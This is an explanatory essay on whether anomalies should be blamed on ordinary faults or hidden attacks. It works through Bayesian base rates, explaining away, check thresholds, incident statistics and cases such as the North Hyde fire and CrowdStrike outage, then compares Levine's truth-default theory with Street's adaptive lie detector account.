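# Whether it is rational to explain away anomalies when ordinary causes are far more common than hidden attacks

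## What explaining away an anomaly means, with the arithmetic

An anomaly is an observation that departs from a system's normal behavior and has no known cause yet. The cause may be mundane, meaning ordinary and unintended, such as a worn part, a software bug, a human error or chance. Or it may be a covert attack, a deliberate act by someone who tries to hide the act or their role in it. Explaining an anomaly away means lowering the probability of an attack because a mundane cause already accounts for what happened. This habit looks sound because mundane causes are usually far more common than attacks, but attackers can know about it too.

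At 23:21 on 20 March 2025, a large transformer at the North Hyde substation in west London tripped, meaning that its protection systems cut it off from the grid. A minute later the fire brigade took the first call about a fire there. A neighbouring transformer tripped at 23:49, and 66,919 customers lost power, including Heathrow Airport, which closed for most of the next day. The first transformer, in service since 1968, could have failed on its own, or somebody could have sabotaged it. According to the *North Hyde Review Interim Report* (2025) by the National Energy System Operator, which directs Britain's transmission network, the Metropolitan Police's counter-terrorism command made the first investigative assessment, and on 25 March the police said they had found no evidence that the incident was suspicious. Inspectors later attributed the fire to moisture in the insulation around a high-voltage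 connection. According to the BBC's *Five things we now know about the fire that shut Heathrow down*, National Grid, which owned the transformer, had known of signs of moisture since July 2018.

That night, the old transformer was a more likely cause than an attack, but the police still looked for an attacker. Some arithmetic helps explain why it could be reasonable both to suspect the transformer and to search for an attacker.

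### Bayes' rule in odds form

There are no usable figures for sabotage in the North Hyde case, so this example is invented. Suppose a pump at a waterworks stops one night and runs again when the operator resets it. The chance that an ordinary fault causes this glitch on a given day is 1 in 100, and the chance that an attack causes it is 1 in 10,000. These are the base rates, meaning how often each cause operates in the relevant class of cases (here, days on which this pump runs) before anyone considers the details of this particular night.

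Once the glitch has happened, we can ignore the days without one. Faults stop the pump on 100 days for every day that an attack does, so the odds of attack against fault are 1 to 100, and the probability of attack is 1/101, or about 1%.

Now the operator reads the log and finds a remote login from an unfamiliar address, one minute before the pump stopped. Suppose such an entry turns up in a quarter of attacks and in 1 of every 200 ordinary failures. Dividing 0.25 by 0.005 gives 50. This is the likelihood ratio, the number of times more probable the evidence is under one cause than under the other. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, multiplies the odds held before the evidence by the likelihood ratio. With $A$ for attack, $F$ for fault and $E$ for the log entry,

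$$\frac{P(A\mid E)}{P(F\mid E)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(F)}\times\frac{P(E\mid A)}{P(E\mid F)}=\frac{1}{100}\times 50=\frac{1}{2}.$$

Odds of 1 to 2 are a probability of one in three, about 33%. This is the posterior probability, which is the probability of a cause after combining the base rate with the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* uses this standard term.

So a log entry that is fifty times more likely under an attack than under a fault still leaves a fault twice as likely as an attack. The ratio would have to be 100 to make the two equally likely. A clean log lowers the probability of an attack only slightly. Three quarters of attacks and nearly all faults leave no such entry, so a clean log lowers the operator's estimate from 1% to about 0.75%.

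The calculation is only as accurate as its base rates, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such starting plausibilities are often vague. Because attacks are rare and meant to stay hidden, an estimate of their base rate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The fault rate in this table stays at 1 in 100.

| Daily rate of attacks that cause the glitch | Probability of attack after the glitch | After the log entry as well |
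|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 83% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 33% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

### How one cause explains away another

So far the operator has weighed two causes without direct evidence about either. Explaining away in the strict sense starts when she opens the cabinet and finds a burnt-out relay.

The usual treatment of this pattern comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who used diagrams in which arrows run from causes to their effects. *Bayesian Networks* (Pearl and Russell, 2010) gives the stock example of a wet pavement. The wetness makes it more likely that rain fell and more likely that the sprinkler is on. If someone then sees the sprinkler running, rain becomes less likely again. Apart from the seasons, which affect both, rain and the sprinkler are unrelated, but once someone has seen the wet pavement, evidence for one is a reason to doubt the other.

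In a puzzle from Stanford's artificial intelligence course CS221, burglaries and earthquakes each happen independently with probability 5%, and either one sets off an alarm. When the alarm rings, the probability of a burglary rises from 5% to 51%. Learning that there was an earthquake lowers it back to 5%.

The earthquake removes only the suspicion raised by the alarm, so the probability of burglary falls back to 5%, where it was before the alarm, but no lower. Likewise, if the pump's relay burnt out by itself, and a burnt-out relay is enough to stop the pump, the probability of attack falls from 1% to 1 in 10,000, the same as on any day without an anomaly.

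Evidence against an ordinary cause also makes an attack more likely. *d-Separation Without Tears* (2000), a tutorial on the causal inference blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, points out that refuting one of two causes implies the other. In practice, evidence refutes a cause only partly. Suppose an engineer who finds nine faults in ten inspects the pump and finds none. She would miss only a tenth of faults, so the odds of attack rise from 1:100 to 1:10, and the probability rises to about 9%.

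None of this is a law about causes in general. Wellman and Henrion (1993), in *Explaining 'explaining away'*, showed that confirming one cause can also raise belief in another, and they identified the property that decides which way the inference goes. They call it product synergy. For two causes that are each either present or absent, and a glitch $G$ that somebody has observed, the fault explains away the attack when

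$$P(G\mid A,F)\,P(G\mid \text{neither}) \;<\; P(G\mid A\text{ only})\,P(G\mid F\text{ only}).$$

The pump satisfies this condition because it never stops when neither cause is present, which makes the left side zero. A door found open in the morning may not satisfy it. Suppose the cleaners occasionally leave the door open, and otherwise it opens only if the lock has failed and an intruder has tried the handle. Discovering that the lock had failed then makes an intruder more likely, even though a broken lock sounds like an ordinary explanation that would end the inquiry.

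Druzdzel and Henrion (2013), in *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes*, give an example in which one effect has three possible causes. If the state of the third cause is known, evidence for one of the other two makes the other less likely, but if the third is unknown, at even odds, the same evidence makes the other more likely. They also proved that this reversal cannot happen when each cause has its own separate chance of producing the effect, which is roughly the pump's situation. Still, an operator who relies on explaining away is assuming something about how the causes combine, and that assumption can be wrong.

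For hidden attacks, the assumption most likely to fail is Druzdzel and Henrion's simpler requirement that no arrow connect the two causes. A saboteur who stops the pump by burning out the relay violates it, because the attack causes the fault and the fault causes the glitch. The operator would therefore find a burnt-out relay whether it was sabotaged or failed on its own.

Suppose every attack on this pump works through the relay, and that ordinary burn-outs occur on 1 day in 100 and deliberate ones on 1 day in 10,000. After the operator finds the burnt-out relay, the probability of attack is about 1%, the same as before she opened the cabinet. If only one attack in five works through the relay and the rest stop the pump some other way, finding the burnt-out relay lowers the probability to about 0.2%. How much the discovery lowers the probability of attack therefore depends on how often attackers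 target the relay, which an operator seldom knows.

She can still ask what burnt out the relay. The possible causes are now age and sabotage, and twenty years of corrosion on the contacts would make sabotage less likely, provided that saboteurs don't target old relays in particular.

### Believing, closing and checking

Someone who says "It was just a fault" may be stating a belief, ending an inquiry or declining an inspection, and people often do all three at once. Only the belief follows from the arithmetic so far.

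Believing that the cause was mundane means assigning it a probability, here 99%, that changes as evidence comes in. The operator closes the case by settling on an explanation and acting on it, which here means writing "relay failure" in the book, throwing the relay away and no longer collecting evidence. Without the relay, the explanation is harder to retract. Pearl makes this distinction in *Distributed Revision of Composite Beliefs*, where "commitments" means the categorical acceptance of whichever hypotheses together best explain the evidence, as distinct from assigning each a degree of belief. Pearl and Russell describe "plain beliefs" as sentences that people tentatively accept as "true for all practical purposes" and can later retract.

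Declining to check is a decision about money and time. The operator can be nearly sure that a fault stopped the pump and still send for an engineer. She can also decide against the engineer but keep the case open, by bagging the relay and saving the logs in case the pump stops again next week. This takes almost no time or money, but people overlook it when they assume that believing an explanation means closing the case.

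At North Hyde, finding no evidence of an attack was separate from finding the cause. The authorities kept investigating the cause for more than three months, although they had no evidence of an attack. The police reported no sign of foul play within five days of the fire. On 6 May NESO still gave the root cause as unknown, with forensic fire investigators at work. The final report, which gives the cause, came out on 2 July, according to the page for NESO's *North Hyde Review*.

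### When a check pays

Let the check cost 5 and let an undetected attack cost 1,000, in whatever currency. If $p$ is the probability of attack, leaving the pump alone carries an expected loss of $p \times 1{,}000$. Checking costs 5 every time and, if the check never misses, prevents the loss. Checking is the better choice when

$$p > \frac{\text{cost of the check}}{\text{loss prevented}} = \frac{5}{1{,}000} = 0.5\%.$$

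This is the decision threshold. After the glitch, the operator's probability of an attack is 1%, twice the threshold, so the check is worth making even though the cause is almost certainly a fault. Over a hundred such nights, she spends 500 on checks, and about one of them finds an attack, which saves about 1,000.

Whether she should run the check depends on a few assumptions. If the check catches only 40% of attacks, the average loss it prevents falls to 400 and the threshold rises to 1.25%, so at 1% she should not run it. A check that costs 50 has a threshold of 5%, which makes it too expensive after the glitch alone but easily worth it after the suspicious log entry. With the original figures, the check stops being worth its cost once attacks are rarer than about 1 in 20,000. If she has already found the burnt-out relay, a further check is worth its price only if at least half of all attacks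 would work through the relay.

Evolutionary medicine uses the same formula. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, asks when an animal should run from a noise that could be a lion. If running uses 100 calories and an attack would do harm equivalent to losing 10,000, the animal should run whenever the probability of a lion exceeds 1%. An animal that runs at that threshold is behaving normally, even though 99% of its flights are false alarms. Nesse uses this to explain why panic, cough and fever so often seem excessive. People likewise put up with a smoke detector that goes off over burnt toast because a missed fire is so much worse than a false alarm.

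The principle supports only responses that do little harm if the suspicion is wrong, such as sending an engineer. Naming the night technician as a saboteur would do far more harm if it were wrong, and a probability of 33% comes nowhere near justifying it. Doctors also have to match their response to the probability. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived two thresholds for them, a lower one at which testing becomes worthwhile and a higher one at which the doctor should treat without waiting for a test. For the pump, the higher threshold would be the probability at which the operator should disconnect it from the network before investigating.

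### The two positions

People who defend presuming a fault argue from the 99% figure. An operator who presumes a fault will nearly always be right, will waste little on checks and will rarely accuse an innocent colleague. Human communication seems to rely on a similar presumption of honesty, which researchers call the truth-default.

The critics accept Bayes' rule but object to the numbers put into it. They have in mind an adaptive adversary, an attacker who chooses when and how to act based on how the defender reasons. Such an attacker will favour whatever looks most like a burnt-out relay and try to keep the operator's estimate just below her threshold. The critics think the 1 in 10,000 and the factor of 50 describe attackers who have not yet worked out how she uses those numbers.

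## The case for presuming an ordinary fault

Engineers who presume a fault sometimes cite Hanlon's razor, the maxim that nobody should attribute to malice what stupidity adequately explains. The argument for it is partly that attacks are rare and partly that people who hunt for a nonexistent attacker may neglect the repair or apply the wrong remedy. Some innocent nurses have gone to prison because of suspicions that grew out of coincidences at their hospitals.

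### What usually causes outages

Telecom operators in the European Union must report serious outages to their national regulators, which send a yearly summary to the Union's cybersecurity agency. *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025) counted 188 incidents for that year. System failures, such as software bugs and broken hardware, caused 113 of them. Human error caused 35, natural events such as floods and storms caused 25, and malicious acts caused 15, or 8%.

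Few of those malicious acts resemble the covert attack that worries the critics. Seven involved cut cables, three arson and three cable theft. Nearly half of the malicious incidents since 2012 were denial-of-service attacks, in which the attacker floods a service with traffic, and an operator can usually recognise these. Only 2%, or about two incidents in thirteen years, involved somebody exploiting a software vulnerability, although a further 28% of the causes are labelled "other".

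The 8% is also an average over very different events, so somebody who presumes a fault should start from the rate for the kind of thing that broke. Operators recorded a cut cable in 41 of the 2024 incidents, of which seven were malicious and 14 were human error, such as a digger hitting a line. Malice therefore accounts for 17% of cut cables, twice its share of outages in general. If engineers have ruled out the weather and equipment failure, it accounts for one in three.

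The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) gives comparable figures for IT outages at banks, insurers and other financial firms. These firms reported 3,383 major incidents in 2025. They attributed half to system failure, 32% to external events, 19% to faulty processes and 12% to human error, and could name more than one cause per incident. They classed 10% of the incidents as cybersecurity-related.

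The 10% figure leaves out about 15% of the year's incidents because the authorities had not received final reports on them by early February 2026. Cases that take a long time to close could well include more attacks, but even if every excluded incident had been an attack, the share would rise only to about 24%. The count also exaggerates the number of separate faults, because one failure at a shared supplier can produce dozens of reports.

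A wider set of figures gives the presumption much less support. The cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also keeps a public database of incidents from many sectors, including hospitals, energy and public administration. In 2024 system failures in the database outnumbered malicious acts by 753 to 466. In 2025 malicious acts outnumbered system failures by 941 to 447, and in 2026, up to the middle of June, they did so by 954 to 305.

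| Series | Source | Incidents | System failure | Human error | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU telecoms, 2012–2024 | Naydenov and colleagues | 1,930 | 65% | 20% | 6% |
| EU telecoms, 2024 | Naydenov and colleagues | 188 | 60% | 19% | 8% |
| EU finance, 2025 | European Supervisory Authorities | 3,383 | 50% | 12% | 10% (cybersecurity-related) |
| All sectors, 2024 | ENISA | 1,508 | 50% | 12% | 31% |
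| All sectors, 2025 | ENISA | 1,954 | 23% | 16% | 48% |

In *Incident Reporting* (2026), a blog post from the Austrian computer emergency response team CERT.at, Otmar Lendl doubts that anyone can tell whether attackers really became that much busier in a year. He compares the reversal to hospital statistics in which violence suddenly replaces accidents as the main cause of emergency treatment. Anyone publishing such a figure would first have to ask whether the reporting had changed. Lendl thinks the European reporting probably did change, because EU countries have been adopting a new security law, NIS2, at different times. In the Austrian data, malicious causes make up a much higher share of voluntary reports than of mandatory ones. He concludes that the European figures aren't fit for making decisions.

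The database partly supports his suspicion. It contains no incidents of "unknown" cause before 2025 and 473 in that year. Near misses and cyber threats also first appear as categories in 2025, with 170 reports between them, most of which presumably involve an attacker. But subtracting all 170 from the malicious acts would still leave them ahead by 771 to 447, so the new categories can't fully explain their lead. The figures for hours of lost service are also inconclusive. Users lost more hours to malicious acts than to system failures in 2024 (805 million against 619 million) but far fewer in 2025 (22 million against 187 million).

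Presuming an ordinary fault is fairly well supported when a phone network or a bank's systems go down, since attacks account for roughly one in ten serious incidents in those sectors. Hospitals and town halls can't assume that the same rate applies to them. All of these counts also omit attacks that nobody recognised, which is the critics' main complaint about them.

### Why most alarms are false

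Serious outages are rare, and people investigate them at length. The presumption of an ordinary fault matters more often with minor oddities, which computers log by the thousand every day. The odds of an innocent cause are also far higher for these oddities than for serious outages.

The best-known calculation is in Axelsson's 2000 paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. Axelsson imagined a small site with a few dozen computers and a couple of dozen users. Each day its machines write a million audit records, which are log entries of what users and programs do. Axelsson assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. Twenty records in a million therefore belong to an intrusion, a base rate of 2 in 100,000.

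Suppose the site installs a detector that catches every intrusion and gives a false alarm on only 1 innocent record in 100,000. An alarm from this detector has a likelihood ratio of 100,000. The suspicious login at the invented waterworks had a ratio of 50. But before the alarm, the odds that any given record belonged to an intrusion were only about 1 to 50,000, so the odds afterwards are

$$\frac{1}{50{,}000}\times\frac{1}{1/100{,}000}=2.$$

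Only two-thirds of the detector's alarms are real, even though it never misses an intrusion and almost never flags normal activity. If it caught a more realistic 70% of intrusions, 58% of its alarms would be real.

The detector's performance depends mostly on how rarely it raises a false alarm. Axelsson groups the records into 100,000 events of ten records each and assumes that two of these events are intrusions on an average day. The table uses his assumptions.

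| False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Real share of alarms, if the detector catches every intrusion | Real share, if it catches 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% | 58% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 1.4% |

Even if a detector is right about 99.9% of innocent events, 98 of every 100 alarms it raises are false, because there are almost 100,000 innocent events a day and only two intrusions. Better detection of intrusions barely helps, since it can yield at most two true alarms a day.

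Axelsson assumed two intrusions a day and admits that real figures were hard to get. But his conclusion would hold even if the true number were ten times higher, because with twenty intrusions a day and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, five out of six alarms would still be false.

False alarms also provide the strongest practical argument for presuming an ordinary fault. A hundred a day, at ten minutes each, would take nearly seventeen hours, and Axelsson's site has a single security officer who probably has other duties. Axelsson had no experiments on security staff, so he used studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and large ships. He inferred from these that most operators have lost faith in a device completely by the time half its alarms are false.

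Practitioners report something similar. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 practitioners in security operations centres, where analysts sort through an organisation's alarms. Fourteen agreed that their tools frequently report security events that never happened, and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts overwhelming. The sample is too small and hand-picked to yield a rate, but Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) still describe analysts as facing an overwhelming number of false alarms.

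Alahmadi and her colleagues also interviewed 21 practitioners at seven centres and found that most so-called false positives were what analysts call benign triggers. In these cases the tool correctly spots what it was designed to spot, but there is a legitimate reason for it. For example, it may flag an outdated version of Java that a company keeps because an old program needs it. This might explain why Kokulu and colleagues had earlier found that analysts did not regard false positives as a significant problem. An analyst who immediately recognises the old program may not think of the alarm as false.

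Benign triggers also make the presumption look more reasonable than base rates alone would. The analyst who remembers the old program has found an actual cause for the alarm, as the waterworks operator did when she found the burnt-out relay. Recognizing the program takes knowledge of the particular network, which may be why 18 of the 20 people surveyed thought a human had to take part in the first analysis of a possible attack.

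### Suspected attacks that turned out to be faults

Famous cases of false suspicion are useful as evidence of how such mistakes happen and what harm they do. They can't show how often suspicion is wrong, because people remember them for being wrong.

In November 2011 a pump burnt out at a small water district near Springfield, Illinois. A repairman checked the control system's logs and found a login from a Russian internet address five months earlier. The state's terrorism and intelligence centre circulated a report that hackers had broken in and destroyed the pump by switching it on and off. When the report became public, newspapers said it might be the first foreign cyberattack to damage American infrastructure.

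The login belonged to Jim Mimlitz, a contractor who had helped set up the system. He had been on holiday in Russia when the district asked him to look at some data, so he logged in from there. His username was in the log next to the Russian address, but nobody had phoned him. Federal investigators found no evidence of an intrusion, and the pump had simply failed.

The repairman's discovery seemed damning because it looked like the unfamiliar login in the waterworks example, but it was much weaker evidence. That login came one minute before the pump stopped. In Illinois the search went back five months, and a search that long will often turn up something odd. Suppose that an innocent but unfamiliar login occurs on one day in 200. The chance of finding at least one in 150 days of logs is then

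$$1-\left(\frac{199}{200}\right)^{150}\approx 53\%.$$

Even if every attack left such a login, finding one would be less than twice as likely after an attack as after a fault. If the odds of an attack were 1 to 100 beforehand, finding the login would raise the probability of an attack from 1% to just under 2%.

The mistake led to a federal investigation, and an official report of a foreign attack went uncorrected for nearly two weeks. A telephone call to Mimlitz could have explained the login on the first day.

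The suspicion passed much more quickly on 19 July 2024, when Windows computers around the world began to crash and would not restart. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments. The cause was a faulty configuration file sent out by CrowdStrike, an American company that makes software to detect intruders on its customers' computers, though many people first guessed it was a cyberattack. The software tried to read a twenty-first item of data when it had received only twenty, and because it runs deep inside Windows, the error crashed the whole machine. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices.

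CrowdStrike knew what it had just sent out. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes and announced within hours that the outage was not a cyberattack, so the false suspicion did little harm compared with the outage. But acting on that suspicion would have slowed recovery, because a firm that thinks an intruder is crashing its computers will isolate them and preserve the disks as evidence. Here it only had to start each machine in safe mode and delete one file.

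People who presume a fault can also argue from the CrowdStrike case that precautions against attack cause faults too. CrowdStrike's software had deep access to Windows because it needs it to catch intruders. But criminals were soon sending CrowdStrike's customers fake repair tools, so a firm that had correctly diagnosed a fault still had to look out for an attack.

Spain and Portugal lost power at about half past twelve on 28 April 2025. That afternoon the president of Andalusia, Juan Manuel Moreno, said that a blackout on such a scale pointed to a cyberattack. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, provisionally ruled one out the next day. But a judge at the national criminal court opened an inquiry into possible sabotage, and government specialists kept examining the computer systems of the grid and the power companies.

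The Spanish government's investigators reported in June that they had found no evidence of a cyberattack. They blamed a rise in voltage that the grid couldn't control. Too few power stations could hold the voltage down, and some of those did less than the rules required. As the voltage rose, protective devices disconnected generators to prevent damage. Some of those generators had been helping to keep the voltage down, so losing them pushed it higher, and more generators disconnected. In October an expert panel convened by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, also described a cascade of excessive voltage, the first known to have blacked out a European grid.

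Moreno had reasoned from the size of the blackout, which is natural when nothing like it has happened before. But complicated systems also fail in new ways without being attacked. Two months earlier, the system that euro-area banks use for large payments had stopped for about ten hours. According to the European Supervisory Authorities, a storage component had malfunctioned in a way that nobody had observed in similar systems. The novelty of a failure is evidence of an attack only if attacks produce novel failures more often than faults do, and it isn't obvious that they do.

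The suspicion of an attack in Spain took up weeks of specialists' time and led to a court inquiry. It doesn't seem to have delayed the repair, since most of the power was back by the next morning. The specialists also found security weaknesses that an attacker could have exploited, so the search was useful even though there had been no attack.

### What the presumption does not excuse

An alarm that is almost certainly false can still be worth checking, as the glitch at the waterworks was. With Axelsson's worst detector, 98% of alarms are false. At the same costs of 5 for a check and 1,000 for an undetected attack, checking all 102 alarms in a day costs 510 and, if the checks never miss, prevents losses of 2,000. If a check costs 50, the day's checks cost 5,100, which is more than the losses they prevent, so the site needs a cheaper initial check or a detector with fewer false alarms.

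Axelsson treats ignoring alarms as a bad habit that operators learn from using a poor detector, and he mentions old security lore that intruders should exploit staff who are used to false alarms.

This habit harmed the American retailer Target in 2013. As Alahmadi and colleagues recount, the company had recently spent $1.6 million on a malware detection tool. The tool raised an alarm when thieves installed software to steal customers' card details. Analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm on to colleagues in Minneapolis, who took no action.

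The absence of an alarm can mislead people in the same way. If a detector catches 70% of intrusions, an event that raises no alarm has a more than 99.999% chance of being innocent. The site would still miss about six intrusions every ten days, because almost 100,000 events a day raise no alarm. The site can therefore check some of these events occasionally while still presuming that nearly all of them are harmless.

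Defenders of the presumption can accept all of this, since they claim only that a fault is the better first guess, one that evidence can overturn. They also have a reason to keep checking for attacks. The European Supervisory Authorities suggest that cybersecurity incidents are such a small share of the total because banks' safeguards and detection work. If that's right, the low base rate depends partly on the checking, and a bank that stopped checking could no longer rely on it.

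## Truth-default theory and the value of believing by default

People usually presume that others are honest, much as they presume that a fault has an ordinary cause. An operator whose technician says "I changed that relay last week" will normally believe him without considering that he might be lying. The communication researcher Timothy Levine argues that this habit serves people well, even though some lies go undetected. His truth-default theory is probably the best-developed case for believing first and doubting only when something prompts it.

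### What Levine claims

Levine published the theory in 2014, and people have since used it well outside psychology. The defence lawyer Targow (2020) attached Levine's whole paper to *Appellant's Second Supplemental Brief* in a California murder appeal. The trial judge had not let the defence make its opening statement until the prosecution finished its case. Targow argued that the jurors therefore had no context for doubting a key witness while she testified.

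Levine defines the truth-default as a passive presumption that other people are honest. The possibility of a lie may never occur to the listener, or she may consider it, find too little evidence and fall back on believing. Truth-bias, a related quantity that experimenters can measure, is the share of messages that people judge honest, whether or not the messages are honest.

Asking people "truth or lie?" to measure truth-bias makes them think about lying, so Levine expects people to believe even more outside the laboratory. His 2014 paper cites experiments by David Clare in which people talked to someone or watched a recorded interview, with some of the content true and some false. Of the participants who wrote down their thoughts before anyone had raised the subject of honesty, fewer than 5% mentioned honesty or deception.

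Levine thinks this default is adaptive, meaning that it benefits both the individual and the species. People who had to verify every remark could hardly cooperate, and since most remarks are honest, believing them is usually correct. He also thinks societies protect themselves by deterring lies, which takes less effort than detecting them. Parents, religions and legal systems nearly everywhere forbid deception, and most people lie only when the truth would get in the way of something they want.

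Certain events, which Levine calls triggers, can end the default:

- the speaker has an apparent motive to lie;
- the speaker's manner seems dishonest;
- the story contradicts itself;
- the story contradicts something the listener knows;
- a third party warns the listener.

A strong enough trigger makes the listener suspicious, and she starts to scrutinise what she has heard. She needs more evidence to conclude that the speaker lied. She suspends judgment between these two thresholds, but Levine doesn't think people can do so indefinitely. He thinks they either find the evidence or eventually go back to believing the speaker.

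Unlike the decision threshold at the waterworks, Levine's thresholds describe what people do, so a listener may not become suspicious at the point where suspicion starts to do more good than harm.

Watching a speaker's face does little to reveal a lie. Levine reports that some people look more honest than others, but that this has almost nothing to do with whether they are lying. People discover most lies later, through a confession or evidence that contradicts the story. Active questioning works much better than watching. In one set of experiments, experts who could question suspected cheaters freely were right more than 90% of the time.

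### A few people tell most of the lies

For *The Prevalence of Lying in America*, Serota, Levine and Boster (2010) asked 1,000 American adults how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours. Sixty percent said none, and 5% of respondents told almost half of all the lies. According to the British Psychological Society, a later survey of nearly 3,000 people in Britain found the same pattern, with 9.7% of the sample counting as prolific liars.

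These figures come from people's own reports about lying, so they may be off. If the American ones are roughly right, the average member of the dishonest 5% tells about nineteen times as many lies as the average member of the other 95%. A base rate averaged over everybody would then overstate the risk from most colleagues and greatly understate the risk from a few, but a listener who can't tell which kind she is dealing with has only that average to use.

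### How often a believer is right

Hee Sun Park and Levine worked out how the mix of truths and lies affects a judge's accuracy. With $t$ for the share of messages that are honest,

$$\text{accuracy} = (\text{truth accuracy}\times t) + (\text{lie accuracy}\times(1-t)).$$

Truth accuracy is the share of honest messages that the judge correctly believes, and lie accuracy is the share of lies that she catches. The usual figures for both come from Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of deception judgments*, who pooled the results of studies with 24,483 judges. On average these judges correctly classified 61% of truths and 47% of lies. When half of the messages are honest, that gives

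$$(0.61\times 0.5)+(0.47\times 0.5)=54\%,$$

which is barely better than tossing a coin. The table compares this typical judge with somebody who believes everything.

| Share of messages that are honest | Typical judge is right | Someone who always believes is right |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 60.9% | 99% |
| 90% | 59.6% | 90% |
| 50% | 54% | 50% |
| 0% | 47% | 0% |

Believing every message is more accurate than the typical person's judgment once more than about 55% of messages are honest. Most experiments use equal numbers of truths and lies, a mix in which judging looks slightly better. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) calls this design ubiquitous.

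The typical judge does so badly because her suspicions barely distinguish lies from truths. She calls 47% of lies deceptive, but also 39% of truths, so her verdict of "lie" has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. Among 1,000 messages containing ten lies, she would catch about five lies and wrongly doubt 386 honest statements. If she worked with the people she doubted, those wrongful doubts would do her serious harm.

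In the first row of the table, a person who always believes is right 99% of the time but catches no lies. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of success when one missed lie can do great harm.

The last row matters most for covert attacks. A deceiver can lie every time he talks about what he is hiding, and someone who always believes him will then be wrong every time. The other 990 honest messages give no protection, because they come from other people or from him on other subjects. Levine's own account of motives supports this conclusion. If people lie mainly when the truth would thwart them, lies will cluster in conversations where a truthful answer would expose the speaker.

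### What the experiments tested

The Park–Levine formula is partly true by definition, because overall accuracy is always the average of accuracy on truths and accuracy on lies, weighted by the proportion of each. But the formula also assumes that these two accuracies stay the same when the proportions change, and that could be false. Judges who noticed that nearly everyone was lying to them might become more suspicious, and overall accuracy would then no longer change linearly with the proportion of truths.

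In *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, Levine, Clare and colleagues (2014) varied the share of honest messages in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 people. Accuracy rose linearly with that share in all three, with an average correlation of 0.61. The pattern held whether the judges took part in the conversation or only watched, whether or not they already knew the speaker, and whether they had previously been exposed to truths or to lies.

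That is fairly good evidence that people don't adjust to the proportion of lies on their own. It may be weaker evidence about what they do once they know the proportion, since a judge learns very little from hearing a run of lies unless she finds out that they were lies. A target of covert attacks usually doesn't find out that they were attacks either.

### Street's adaptive lie detector

The psychologist Chris Street accepts that people usually believe each other but denies that believing is a default. In his adaptive lie detector account, people use whatever information seems most useful. In *ALIED*, Street (2015) separates clues about a particular statement, such as a confession or the amount of detail, from general knowledge about the setting, such as "salespeople often lie to me". When the clues are weak, people rely on the general knowledge. They mostly believe each other because they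 know that most people are honest in daily life. On this account, people who expect lies should lean towards disbelief just as readily.

In *Inferring Others' Hidden Thoughts*, Street, Bischof and colleagues (2015) tested this on 80 people with an invented trivia game. They told participants that more than 450 players had been left alone with a chance to cheat and had all later denied cheating. The participants had to say which denials were lies.

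Participants first learned how much to trust four cues, such as a higher-pitched voice. A cue appeared on the screen, the participant guessed "truth" or "lie", and the computer showed the correct answer. The players were fictional, so the researchers could set how informative each cue was. Depending on the cue, players who showed it told the truth between 20% and 80% of the time, and a cue at 50% was useless.

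The researchers then told half of the participants that the game was so hard that most successful players must have cheated, and the other half that it was easy and most had no need to cheat. All participants judged another 80 denials, this time without learning the answers. When the cue was useless, participants who thought the game was easy judged 67% of the denials truthful, compared with 41% for those who thought it was hard. What participants had been told about the game affected their judgments less when the cue was more informative.

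Bayes' rule produces the same pattern. If one judge starts out thinking that 60% of players are honest and another thinks 40% are, a useless cue leaves them 20 points apart. A cue that favours honesty by 4 to 1 moves them to about 86% and 73%, only 13 points apart. A Bayesian model fitted the group results slightly better than a model in which people use only the stronger piece of information, but the difference was not statistically significant. The two models fitted individual participants' answers about equally well.

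The experiment shows that people can lean towards disbelief when someone gives them a reason, but it is weaker evidence about what they do unprompted. The participants read the names of cues on a screen and never met a speaker. They also had to give a verdict on every trial, so nobody could remain in the passive state that Levine describes. Street and his colleagues told every group something about the game's difficulty, though they suspect that a group told nothing would have leaned towards believing.

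### How to tell the two accounts apart

In *Lie–truth judgments*, Levine and Street (2024) compared their accounts and agreed that the two make many of the same predictions about behaviour. They still disagree about the mental process. Street thinks people reach "truth" and "lie" in the same way, by weighing information. Levine thinks people need a trigger to reach "lie" but can reach "truth" without any thought.

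Street and Levine disagree most clearly about places where most people lie. Street predicts that a judge who expects this will become more accurate as the share of lies rises, the reverse of the usual trend. If she swapped the two figures from Bond and DePaulo, catching 61% of lies and believing 47% of truths, she would be right 61% of the time when everybody lied. Levine predicts that accuracy will fall as long as people still lean towards belief. He writes on his website, in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, that he has never seen a bias towards disbelief in his own data, even among people he had made suspicious. Street can point to other studies that found one, including work with police officers, and to the 41% in his own experiment.

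Levine could answer that telling people most players cheated is a third-party warning, which is one of his triggers. Street objects that the list of triggers is open-ended, so Levine can count almost anything that causes disbelief as a trigger after the fact. That objection seems fair, and to meet it Levine would have to say in advance which events count. Researchers could then let people learn from experience that most speakers in some setting lie, and ask them what they are thinking, as Clare did, without mentioning lying. If people raised doubts unprompted when no listed trigger had occurred, that would count against a truth default.

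An "unsure" button also helps. Street thinks that much of the bias towards believing is a guess that experimenters force people to make, and Street and Kingstone (2016) found no such bias once people could say they were unsure. Levine's defenders could reply that people choosing between three buttons have already started thinking about deception. Street's practical advice is useful either way. Although he considers the bias a sensible guess, he wants people who judge honesty for a living to notice when they have no informative clues and to withhold judgment. For the waterworks operator, that means writing "cause unknown" in the book.

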